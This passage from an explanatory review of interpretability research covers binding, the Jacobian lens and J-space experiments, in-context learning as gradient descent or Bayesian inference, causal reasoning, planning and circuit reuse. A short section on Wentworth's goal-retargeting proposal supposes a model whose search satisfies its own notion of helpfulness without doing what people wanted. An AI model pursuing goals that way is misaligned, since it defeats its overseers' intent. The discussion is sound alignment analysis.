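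## Representations that many operations can read

A function vector can set a model up to name capitals, but the model also needs to know which country. If an earlier computation identifies the country, it must represent the result in a form that the capital-naming computation can use. Any general mechanism depends on such compatible representations, because it must take values from many sources and pass its results to other operations.

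### Bindings, variables and filters

Suppose a text says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To answer a question about Alice, a model has to keep track of which country goes with which person. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that sufficiently large models in the Pythia and LLaMA families do this by adding a matching vector, called a binding ID, to their representations of a person and that person's country. When the researchers swapped only the two people's binding IDs, the models tended to place Alice in Bangkok. When they also swapped the countries' binding IDs, the original pairing returned.

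The tag doesn't depend on what it's attached to, so it does part of the job of a variable in a computer program. But models don't always use it. Feng and Steinhardt found a different, more direct form of binding in a multiple-choice task. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that looking items up by their place in the text becomes unreliable in the middle of longer lists. Given "Ann loves pie" and asked who loves pie, models also find Ann through the word "pie" or through a pointer directly to "Ann". A formula combining all three routes agreed 95 percent with the models' predictions, which suggests that even this basic operation is a mixture of mechanisms.

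In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for variables in a simpler setting. Their prompts contained triples of unrelated tokens that all followed one rule, such as ABA, in which the third token repeats the first. They describe a circuit with three stages. Heads in early layers replace each token with its role, A or B. Heads in the middle layers then do what an induction head does, but on the roles instead of the tokens, and so predict that an A comes next. Late heads look up which token currently fills role A and output it. Patching the heads' outputs between prompts with different rules changed which role the model filled. The circuit works much like Shanahan and Mitchell's template with slots, but with only two slots.

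In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) studied a reusable selection rule. To find the fruit in a list, a model has to test every item. The researchers found a small number of attention heads whose query vectors encode the test, "is a fruit", separately from the items. When they moved this query into a prompt with another list, in another format or language, the heads picked out the fruit there. If the question comes before the list, the model can instead mark each item as a match or not as it reads it, and then there is no separate test to move to another prompt.

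Each of these mechanisms performs a narrow operation on many kinds of input, and the values it uses are already in the prompt. The next question is what happens to a value the model computes itself.

### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for internal vectors that make a model more likely to produce a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. They drew their hypothesis from a theory of the brain in which many specialised processes share information through one small common channel, called the global workspace.

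Their tool, the Jacobian lens, starts from a small change to the residual stream at some layer. The later layers pass the change on, so it alters the final vector at that position and at every position after it. The Jacobian is the table of these sensitivities, with one entry for each pair of an internal number and a final number. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over positions and over a thousand text samples resembling pretraining data:

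$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final vector at the same or a later position. To read an internal vector, they multiply it by $J_\ell$ and then apply the model's own output step:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

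Here $W_U$ is the output matrix, and the softmax converts its scores to probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words.

Averaging the slope across texts distinguishes directions that generally raise a word's score from those that raise it only in particular contexts. If a direction raises the score of "spider" with a slope of 2 in one text and 0 in another, its average slope is 1. A direction that promotes "spider" in only one unusual context has an average slope near zero.

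An older method, the logit lens, skips the correction and applies the output step directly to the internal vector. It agrees with the Jacobian lens in the last layers but gives mostly noise in earlier ones. The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output from each layer, so it tends to show the answer too early. On a question that required the model to think of Mars and then give its colour, the tuned lens showed "red" from about 38 percent of the way through the network, while the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red".

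Each token in the vocabulary has its own lens vector at each layer. To swap two concepts $s$ and $t$, the researchers put their lens vectors side by side in a matrix $V$ and compute how much of each the current activation $h$ contains. They then exchange the two amounts:

$$c=V^{+}h,\qquad h_{\text{new}}=h+V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big)$$

$V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, and $\sigma$ exchanges the two entries of $c$. The swap turns an activation with 6 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" into one with 1 of "spider" and 6 of "ant", and leaves everything outside those two directions unchanged.

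### One representation, several questions

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" appeared in the lens readout in the middle layers, although the prompt never mentions a spider. After Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8.

After the swap, the model gave the number of legs on an ant, so some later computation must have used the new value. This is more informative than an increased chance of outputting "ant", which one would expect because the lens picks vectors by their effect on output words. On 50 questions with a hidden middle step like this one, the swap produced the answer that matched the new value in 54 percent of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

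The "ant" vector might already contain some "6", in which case the model would not need to compute the answer later. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each kind of swap worked. Swapping the middle step took effect about 17 percent earlier, before the model had computed the answer.

A harder test of sharing is to make the same swap under different questions. On prompts about the capital, language and continent of France, the model gave China's capital, language and continent after "France" was replaced with "China". The full experiment covered four categories (countries, months, animals and number words), with four questions per category and 12 swaps per question, for a total of 192 trials. The expected answer became the model's top choice in 76 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap.

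Success rates varied widely between categories. At normal strength, swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries, 34 of 96 for months and animals combined, and none of 48 for number words. Swaps mostly failed where the original concept had been weak in the readout. The model may handle small numbers by another route, or it may represent them in a shared format that doesn't line up with the vectors for number words. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, so the result for countries doesn't establish that the model uses a shared format for every category.

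Arithmetic shows more clearly how a value passes from one operation to the next. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49, at successively later layers. Replacing 42 with 63 in Sonnet 4.5 made 70 (63 + 7) much more likely. Replacing 21 with 63 instead made 133 (63 × 2 + 7) more likely. The model's use of 63 therefore depended on which intermediate value it replaced.

The model also seemed to represent the multiplication as a value that the researchers could change. A "doubled" vector appeared in the readout, and swapping it for "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. But swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect. The model apparently did the first addition somewhere the lens doesn't read, and put only the result, 21, into the shared format.

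### A small share of the activity

Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that one can build by combining a few lens vectors, usually up to 25, in positive amounts. They limit the number because the vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so with enough lens vectors one could build any activation. The J-space never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variance in the model's activations.

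The researchers tested whether the swaps' effect came from the small share of variance in J-space or from the rest. For each hidden middle step, they built a vector without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same concept in different ways. They split this vector into its J-space part, which typically explained 10 to 15 percent of its variance, and the remainder. Then they repeated the swaps on 90 questions with each part separately.

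| What the researchers swapped | Answers that followed the swap (percent) |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors for the two words | 60 |
| J-space part of the averaged vector | 61 |
| Remainder | 28 |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 6 |

The remainder had some effect, but most of it disappeared when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers. So for these questions, the small part accounted for most of the effect.

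The model's weights also favor lens vectors. In the middle of the network, MLP layers amplified lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. They amplified the output directions of individual neurons no more than random ones. Some attention heads also copy lens vectors from one position to another more faithfully than they copy other directions. Zeroing the top 1 percent of these heads left 67 percent of the 25 highest-ranked lens words in place at the worst-affected layers, while zeroing random heads from the same layers left 86 percent. The model's next-token choice changed at only 5 percent of positions, compared with 2 percent when random heads were zeroed.

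The J-space seems to hold few separate things at once. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had already read appeared in the readout at any moment, and only one or two at any single layer. When the list was all animals, nearly all 80 words appeared by the time the model had read the first few, including words it had not yet reached. That looks like one idea, "animals", spread over many word vectors, so counting 25 active vectors as 25 stored values would be a mistake.

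### What the model can do without it

To suppress the J-space as a whole, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens vectors at every position over a range of layers. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens to avoid simply blocking the answer. Accuracy on the two-step questions fell from near perfect to near zero when they used the widest range of layers.

Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and grammaticality, finding the odd one out and extracting answers from a passage. But it did well below the level of the intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, on analogies, translation, summaries, sonnets and decoding a Caesar cipher. Its performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

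The researchers describe this as a divide between automatic and flexible processing. But most of the tasks on which performance held up also offer the answer in the prompt or ask for a simple label, whereas most of those on which it fell require the model to come up with its own words. Performance dropped sharply on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, even though Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space. Sparing the most likely next tokens does not protect words that the model would need a little later, so some of the damage may be to the preparation of an answer rather than to reasoning.

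A more careful comparison holds the information constant and changes only the task. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish, among other languages, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the question. The swap changed the model's answer to French when the task was to name the language, and from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when the task was to name a famous author in that language. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. The pattern held over eight passages.

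The same thing happened with line lengths. To continue a text with fixed line breaks, a model has to track how many characters a line contains, and Sonnet 4.5 did so without any number appearing in the lens readout. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The swap did not change where the model broke the line.

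In these two experiments, the model continued a passage in the language it was written in and broke lines at the right column without using the shared format. Next-token training rewards both abilities. The model kept the same information in more than one form and used the widely readable one only for some purposes. This is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis that a single mechanism produces most of the model's behavior.

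Ablation results suggest why training would produce the J-space even if ordinary prediction can usually do without it. On text resembling pretraining data, removing the J-space changed predictions much less than on two-step questions, but it mattered at some positions, such as where the next word depended on a botanist's nationality or the subject of a clinical paper. There the model stayed fluent but gave a more generic continuation. Occasional gains from having the J-space, spread over many subjects, would be enough for training to favor a shared format, just as occasional gains lead it to favor copying.

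Another experiment found that one operation on a concept can depend on a representation that a different operation on it doesn't need. The model read a sentence about croissants and the Louvre, which implied France. It could still name the country after the "France" vector was removed from the earlier part of the J-space's range of layers. But when the task was to name any country except the one implied, the same removal made the model about five times as likely to say "France".

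### Before and after assistant training

All these interventions were on Anthropic's assistants. The researchers mainly used Sonnet 4.5, repeated key results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and ran a few experiments on Opus 4.6. Nobody outside the company can repeat the work, because it requires access to the models' internals. Training after the next-word prediction stage could also have produced or reshaped what the researchers found.

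They compared an assistant with the base model it came from. Both models had to copy out a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about something else, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. For both models, the concept appeared among the top five words in the readout in nearly every trial. The models differed in whose reaction the readout reflected. When a user reported taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol and feeling no more pain, the assistant's readout in the middle of that sentence included "unsafe" and "dangerous", while the base model's included "pain", "now" and "feels".

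Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the J-space is present and "load-bearing" before any assistant training. Their readouts from the base model support the claim that it is present. Swaps and ablations on that model would test whether it is load-bearing, but they report only readouts. They also don't know when in pretraining the J-space forms or whether small models have one. Next-token prediction alone therefore probably produces representations of this kind, but how much a base model's answers depend on them is uncertain.

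Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who were among the outside researchers Anthropic invited to comment, call the finding a landmark. Their paper, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, accepts the central functional claim that a small set of representations becomes available to many processes and that routine processing largely bypasses it. Their view is informed but not entirely detached, because they helped develop the brain theory behind the project and exchanged several rounds of questions with one of its lead researchers during the work.

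Dehaene and Naccache question how far the resemblance to the brain's workspace goes. In the theory, information enters the workspace all at once or not at all, and contents compete for room. They thought the first version of the work had not shown this. Anthropic's researchers then fed the model blends of two country names. Early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, and from a little over a third of the way through the network the activations settled on one country or the other. To test competition, the researchers had the model work out a sum silently. The answer appeared in the readout in 95 percent of trials when the sum was the only extra task, and in 72 percent when the model also had to keep another concept in mind. Dehaene and Naccache take this as evidence of limited capacity, but think it is unclear whether the limits resemble human ones. They also note that the J-space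 has no dedicated units. It shares its neurons with everything else, so researchers can't isolate it by removing a particular component.

Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model for the published collection of comments, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic has also released code for the method and a demonstration on open-weight models, so researchers can run the missing interventions on a base model.

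### A format or a mechanism

The lens lists concepts without showing how they fit together. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show which number belongs to which animal. The model must therefore link these concepts in some way that the method misses, perhaps through tags like those that Feng and Steinhardt found. Gurnee and colleagues cite work by Bogdan and Lindsey in which a model stored facts about the person under discussion differently from facts about someone mentioned earlier. The model could answer direct questions only from facts stored in the first way.

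The lens is also limited to single tokens, so it could show "black" but not "blackmail". A variant built from passages that lead up to a given word handles longer names. Using it to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven changed the model's answer about the composer's nationality from Russian to German. Like the tuned lens, this variant sometimes jumps ahead to the answer. The shared format could extend beyond the J-space, and the 10 percent figure applies only to the part that these word vectors capture.

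A general mechanism, in the sense used here, requires a computation, so even a complete account of the format would not settle whether it counts as one. A representation of France that many operations can read doesn't itself look up a capital or a language. Those lookups could be entirely separate, each with its own stored facts, and the swap would work just as well. The attention heads that relay lens vectors do perform the same computation across subjects, but that computation moves information from one place to another.

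Some of the components that read the format are very narrow. In one of Anthropic's models, the researchers found a feature that responds to the concept of water, in any of several languages, together with signs that the text is French. It promotes the beginning of *eau*. Similar features promote the beginning of *amour* for the concept of love and the beginning of *jeu* for the concept of a game. Each feature uses a concept that is general across languages to promote a single French word.

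Suppressing the J-space damages translation, analogies and two-step questions together, but this doesn't by itself show that a single mechanism carries out all three. Separate mechanisms could also fail together if they all read from the J-space. The function induction heads described by Ye and colleagues are better evidence of a shared operation, because the same heads shift both numbers and letters.

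Still, a common format makes general operations far more useful. It lets a doubling operation work on any number that another part of the network has already computed, including in combinations that never occurred in training. Otherwise, the network would need a separate version of the operation for every way it might represent a number. The toolkit version needs something like a common format for its tools to work together. A large collection of narrow rules could benefit too, since rules learned separately could then be chained. The J-space is therefore good evidence that the parts of a model can exchange results, but much weaker evidence about how general those parts are.

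## Learning and search algorithms inside the network

The most ambitious proposals for a general mechanism are complete algorithms. One would be a learning procedure that fits a rule to any set of examples, and another would be a search procedure that finds steps leading to any goal. Either would run during the forward pass, the single pass through the layers that produces next-token probabilities, while the weights stay fixed.

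### One step of gradient descent in an attention layer

Developers train the network by gradient descent. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that one simplified attention layer can carry out a step of gradient descent on the examples in a prompt.

Their task was linear regression. In the simplest case, the prompt contains $N$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ that all lie on a line $y = wx$, and the network has to predict $y$ for a new $x$ without being given the slope $w$. The error of a guessed slope, and the change that one step of gradient descent makes to it, are

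$$L(w)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(wx_i-y_i)^2,\qquad \Delta w=-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(wx_i-y_i)\,x_i$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input is 3, the initial slope is zero and the step size is 0.4. The step gives a slope of 0.4 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) / 2 = 2, so the prediction is 2 × 3 = 6.

An attention layer can compute the output 6 for the input 3 without working out the slope. The keys hold the example inputs 1 and 2, the values hold their outputs 2 and 4, and the query holds 3. The layer multiplies each value by the product of its key and the query, then adds the results, which gives 2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3) = 30. Scaling this by 0.4 / 2 gives 6. This layer differs from a standard one only in omitting the softmax, which would turn the products of keys and query into attention weights that add up to one.

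The layer's weights contain the step size but nothing about the slope, so the same layer works for any line. But its accuracy depends on the inputs. Given (1, 2) and (3, 6), which lie on the same line, it would compute a slope of 4 and answer 12, because the larger inputs make the step too long.

To test whether training would find the hand-built construction, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of this type on random regression problems with ten examples each. Its weights matched the construction, and it made the same errors as one step of gradient descent, even on inputs of a different scale from those in training. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) later proved that, on data like these, no single layer of this type can do better than one step of gradient descent. Deeper networks beat plain gradient descent by also learning to transform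 the inputs between steps.

von Oswald and colleagues went on to hypothesise that in-context learning in transformers generally works this way, with induction heads as a special case. They also expected their results to explain only a limited part of a complex process.

### Recognising a task instead of learning it

A network could also do well on a prompt by recognising a task it has already learned. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that a document usually keeps to one subject and form. Biographies, for instance, tend to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next token well, a model has to infer what kind of document it is reading, which they call the latent concept. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", it can make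 the same inference and answer "Polish". Its prediction averages over the possible concepts:

$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\int p(\text{output}\mid\text{concept},\text{prompt})\;p(\text{concept}\mid\text{prompt})\;d(\text{concept})$$

Suppose nationality and occupation are the only possible concepts, and they are equally likely at first. If each example is four times as probable under nationality, three examples raise the odds of nationality to 64 to 1, and the model answers almost entirely as if nationality were the task. The examples help the model identify the task, but they don't teach it where Curie came from.

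Prompts like this are unusual text, since biographies rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that an ideal predictor still settles on the right concept if each example carries enough information to outweigh the unusual transitions. They also assumed that the concept was among those that generated the training data. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the theorem does not cover arbitrary prompts in natural language.

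That assumption separates the two accounts. Gradient descent could fit a line that never appeared in training, whereas inference over the training tasks can only choose among those tasks or blend them. Recognizing a task would still involve a shared computation, weighing the evidence, but the skills it selects could be narrow, as with function vectors.

### How many tasks training has to include

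In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues controlled how many tasks a network trains on to test which of these it learns. Each task was a linear rule with eight weights, and each prompt gave up to 16 noisy examples of one rule. They trained transformers on a fixed set of rules, then tested them on new ones.

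Two ideal methods served as benchmarks. The first averages the training rules, giving more weight to those that fit the examples better. No method can have a lower training loss. The second, ridge regression, is the best method for new rules. It uses no information about which rules occurred in training and fits the examples directly, with a mild penalty on large weights.

With up to about 64 training rules, the transformers behaved like the first method and did badly on new rules. As the number rose, they moved towards ridge regression. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 rules, training on more examples of the same rules moved the network back towards the first method. Above it, more examples improved performance on new rules. The network had then learned a method that worked beyond its training tasks, even though the first method would have given a lower training loss. The threshold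 also depended on the network and its training. Larger networks needed more rules, while stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced the number needed.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains why training would settle on a method with a higher loss as a trade-off between loss and complexity. A method that stores every task gets more complex with each one, while a general method stays the same size. If training favours simple solutions at first, a network trained on many tasks will tend to learn the general method first. With long enough training, the network can switch to the memorising method because its loss is lower, and it then stops generalising. The paper's formula, which has three fitted numbers and doesn't use the weights, predicted the outputs of transformers almost perfectly throughout training on three kinds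 of problem. The trade-off may also explain the loss of in-context learning that Chan and colleagues observed.

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) examined the inside of a two-layer network to see whether these methods use the same parts. They trained it on sequences from a set of Markov chains, each with ten states. When the set was large, the network used a statistical form of induction head to find earlier occurrences of the current state and count what had followed them. When the set was small, the second attention layer pooled information from the whole sequence into a vector that identified the chain, and later components used this vector to recall the chain's stored probabilities. For sets of intermediate size, the network first used the general circuit and then replaced it with the memorising one.

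So even a tiny network trained on one type of problem can learn from its context by two quite different circuits. The general solutions in these experiments work only within one family of problems, and being able to fit any linear rule does not give a network the ability to fit other kinds of rule. Web text contains far more than 32,768 kinds of regularity, but that does not by itself show that language models learn a mechanism that works across families.

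### The dispute over real language models

Most of this work trains small networks only on the type of problem used to test them. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that this shows what a transformer can do but doesn't establish what training on text makes it do. They also find the hand-built weights implausible because, at the size of LLaMA-7B, more than 99.99 percent of the entries in the query and key matrices would have to be zero, and the model's actual matrices are far less sparse.

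Shen and colleagues' main test concerns the order of the examples. A gradient step on a batch adds up the contributions of all the examples, so their order cannot matter. The base model LLaMA-7B, however, gave noticeably different probabilities when the same eight examples were reordered. Versions of gradient descent that take the examples one at a time also depend on order, but much less than the model did. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the examples and compared its ten most likely next tokens with those it gave when prompted. These two lists overlapped less than the lists from two prompts with the same examples in different orders.

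This is good evidence against a strict equivalence, but weaker evidence against the idea that gradient steps are one ingredient, because other parts of the network could add the sensitivity to order. The fine-tuning ran for 200 passes over the examples, whereas von Oswald's construction allows one step per layer. The researchers also tested only a few guesses about which weights might form the inner model that gets updated, because testing every subset is infeasible.

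The Bayesian account has also been challenged. If the order of the tosses carries no information, a Bayesian who gives a coin a 60 percent chance of heads must expect their estimate after the next toss to be 60 percent on average. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found that language models violate this condition, and concluded that their in-context learning is not Bayesian. Yet Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, report that small transformers match the exact Bayesian answer to within a thousandth of a bit on tasks designed to make memorisation impossible. Both can be right, because training on one well-defined family of problems pushes a network towards exact reasoning about those problems much more strongly than training on web text does.

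A result from Google Research sounds like a vindication of the gradient-descent account. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that adding context to a prompt has exactly the same effect on a transformer block's output as leaving the context out and changing the weights of its MLP layer. In the simplest version, if $W$ is the first weight matrix of that layer, $a$ is the attention output without the context and $a+\delta$ is the output with it, the smallest such change is

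$$\Delta W=\frac{(W\delta)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

In an example with single numbers, $W = 4$, $a = 2$, and the context adds $\delta = 1$ to $a$, so the block computes 4 × 3 = 12. Raising the weight by 2 gives the same result without the context, since 6 × 2 = 12.

Dherin and colleagues make clear that the network never computes this change. They add that any series of changes can be written as gradient descent on a suitably chosen loss, and that their equivalence holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained network. The equivalence therefore cannot be evidence that training on text produced a learning algorithm. They also found that, on regression problems, the implied changes resemble those that real fine-tuning makes, which is more informative. In *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Innocenti and Achour (2025) extended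 the theorem to more realistic blocks, but again tested it only on simple regression.

Tests on unusual inputs have mostly given evidence against the idea that transformers learn a real algorithm. In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025), a 12-layer transformer trained on regression did far worse than gradient descent when the target values came from a new distribution. The inputs kept the same statistics, so an unsuitable step size doesn't explain the result. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites a similar failure after a shift in the prompts and interprets it as evidence of a shortcut fitted to the training distribution. The single layer that von Oswald and colleagues trained did pass a test of this kind, so networks may match gradient descent most closely when they are too simple to learn anything else.

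*Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) describes models trained on ordinary text as combining general pattern matching with dependence on the statistics of the particular pattern. None of this work shows a language model running gradient descent or exact Bayesian inference on whatever task its prompt contains.

### Counterfactual questions about unfamiliar causal models

A procedure can also be general without learning anything from the prompt. Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, trained a 12-layer transformer on an invented language about cause and effect. They were responding to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's argument that networks trained to predict passive observations can learn only associations.

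Each causal model has four variables, and every variable depends on earlier ones with a weight of −1, 0 or 1, plus a constant and a small random disturbance. There are 59,049 models, each with a name made of four letter tokens. Some training strings contained noisy data, such as the values of the variables after someone had set one of them by force. Others contained answers to counterfactual questions. For example, suppose a variable B equals A plus 1 plus a disturbance, and someone observes A = 2 and B = 3.1. To find what B would have been if A had been 5, one works out that the disturbance was 0.1, changes A to 5 and recomputes B as 5 + 1 + 0.1 = 6.1.

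For 1,000 models chosen at random, the training text contained data but no counterfactual questions. The transformer's average error on counterfactual questions about these 1,000 was 0.016, compared with 0.017 for the other models and about 2.2 for always giving the average answer. The transformer could not have stored the answers, so it must have combined what it learned about each model from data with a counterfactual procedure it learned from questions about the other models.

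The researchers also looked for the causal models inside the network. They applied a linear probe after the network had read a causal model's name. The probe could recover one of the ten numbers that define the model with near-perfect accuracy, but another with at most 50 percent accuracy, where guessing gives 33. The network's answers were much more accurate than that, so it probably stores some of the numbers in a form the probe can't read. In the example they present, the researchers changed the network's internal vector until the probe's output for one of the causal model's weights was 1 instead of 0, and the network's answers changed to those that are correct for the altered model.

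This is one of the clearest cases of next-token prediction producing a procedure that works on new content, and by the definition used here it would make a good tool in a toolkit. But 58,049 models came with worked questions, all in one format and with one kind of equation. *CausalNTP* (Arpit, 2026) gives a reason for caution about claiming more. In its set-up, transformers trained by ordinary next-token prediction also relied on tokens with no causal bearing on the answer, and so failed outside the training distribution, regardless of the amount of data or the size of the network. *Your Autoregressive Model Already Knows the Causal Graph* (Math and Lienhart) does extract causal structure from trained sequence models, but it uses a separate program to do so.

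### The argument for general-purpose search

Unlike learning from examples, which finds a rule, search finds a way to achieve a goal. In an August 2022 LessWrong post, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It In Trained ML Systems?*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that training should favour a search procedure that accepts a wide range of goals.

His argument rests on how efficient search works. A planner can't try every plan, so a good one uses heuristics, many of which depend more on the surroundings than on the goal. For example, knowing which roads are slow at five o'clock helps with almost any destination. A planner that takes the goal as an input can reuse such knowledge, while separate routines for each goal would each have to store it. Large problems also break up into smaller ones. Getting to a conference involves booking a flight and reaching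 the airport, and a planner that can call itself with each of these as a new goal needs no special mechanism for them.

In a companion post, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), Wentworth proposed to exploit this. If a network contains such a search procedure, its current goal must be stored somewhere. Researchers would find that place, find the network's own representation of the goal they want it to have, and overwrite the current goal with that representation. He acknowledged that this assumes the search exists in this form and that the network has an internal concept close enough to what people mean.

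Both assumptions are open to challenge. A network's goal might be spread across thousands of heuristics, with no single place to overwrite it. Even if there were one, a powerful search could find plans that satisfy the network's concept of helpfulness, for example, without doing what anyone wanted. A more basic problem for language models is that the argument is about what would be efficient, and gradient descent doesn't always find the efficient solution. For example, it failed to learn backward search on Bachmann and Nagarajan's star graphs. A forward pass also has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many search steps can build on one another before the model has to output a token.

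### Planning ahead in poems and chess

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) presents the best-known evidence of planning in a language model. Given the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Using attribution graphs, the researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit" instead. When they added a feature for "green", the model wrote a different line that led up to "green".

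That last experiment is a small version of Wentworth's proposal, because the researchers replaced a goal and the model changed the intermediate words to suit it. But every goal was a word at the end of a line, and the experiment did not show the model comparing several possible lines. The model may have picked the final word by association with carrots and the rhyme, then predicted words that usually come before it. Claude 3.5 Haiku was also trained to be an assistant after it learned next-word prediction, and that later training may have contributed to the result.

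In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma 2 2B before and after instruction tuning. They found no planning on the same rhyming task, where the model improvised one token at a time. On short programming problems, it sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, even when the problems were similar. Instruction tuning refined planning already present in the base model, so next-token training can evidently produce some planning.

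In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) were more willing to conclude that models plan. They found that adding a vector at the end of the first line changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it, in models with about a billion weights or more. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as planning, since preparing for a rhyme sound is less demanding than choosing a particular word in advance.

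Leela Chess Zero, a chess program whose network never trained on text, does something closer to search. Its network is a transformer that treats each square of the board as a token. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined this transformer without the search program it normally runs with. In some positions, its choice of move depended heavily on what it had computed at the squares of later moves, and some attention heads carried information from those squares back to the square of the first move. In positions where the network favored a single line, a probe could read off the best move two turns ahead with 92 percent accuracy. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports signs that the network looks up to seven moves ahead and evaluates alternative lines, though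 both varied a lot with the position.

Leela's goal is always to win. If someone changed that goal inside the network, a search procedure in Wentworth's sense should also be able to look for the quickest way to lose, or to get a knight to a chosen corner. Neither chess study tested this, and the language-model studies changed only the target word or sound in a passage. There is therefore fairly good evidence that at least some models plan towards a particular kind of result, but search that accepts arbitrary goals remains a conjecture.

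## Reuse of the same components across tasks and after fine-tuning

A model without any complete learning or search algorithm could still be general if it used the same components for very different tasks. To test this, researchers map the circuits for several tasks in one model and count the shared components. They also track circuits through further training to see whether a new skill needs new components or uses those already learned from next-token prediction.

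### One copying circuit for two tasks

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared two tasks in GPT-2 medium, which has 384 attention heads. In the first, the model reads that Matthew and Robert enjoyed themselves at a school, and then has to complete "Robert gave a ring to" with "Matthew". In the second, the model is given a solved example, then reads about a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to name the colour of the pencil.

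To complete the sentence about the ring, the model detects that "Robert" has occurred twice, using induction heads and similar heads that respond to repeated words. Inhibition heads carry this information to the last position, where it directs the mover heads' attention away from "Robert". Mover heads copy whatever they attend to, so they copy "Matthew", the only other name. A "negative mover" head also attends to "Robert" and lowers its score.

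The colour task starts the same way, with the model detecting that "pencil" has occurred twice. Here the model uses the repeated word to identify what to look for instead of what to avoid. Content gatherer heads carry information about that word to the last position, and mover heads then copy the pencil's colour. When the researchers stopped the content gatherers from reading the question, accuracy fell to 35 percent, about the same as picking one of the three colours at random.

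The two circuits contained 32 different heads in total, and 25 of these were in both. Of the other seven, four were only in the name-task circuit (the three inhibition heads and the negative mover) and three were only in the colour-task circuit (content gatherers). Two unrelated sets of this size would share about two heads by chance, or more if some heads matter for all text.

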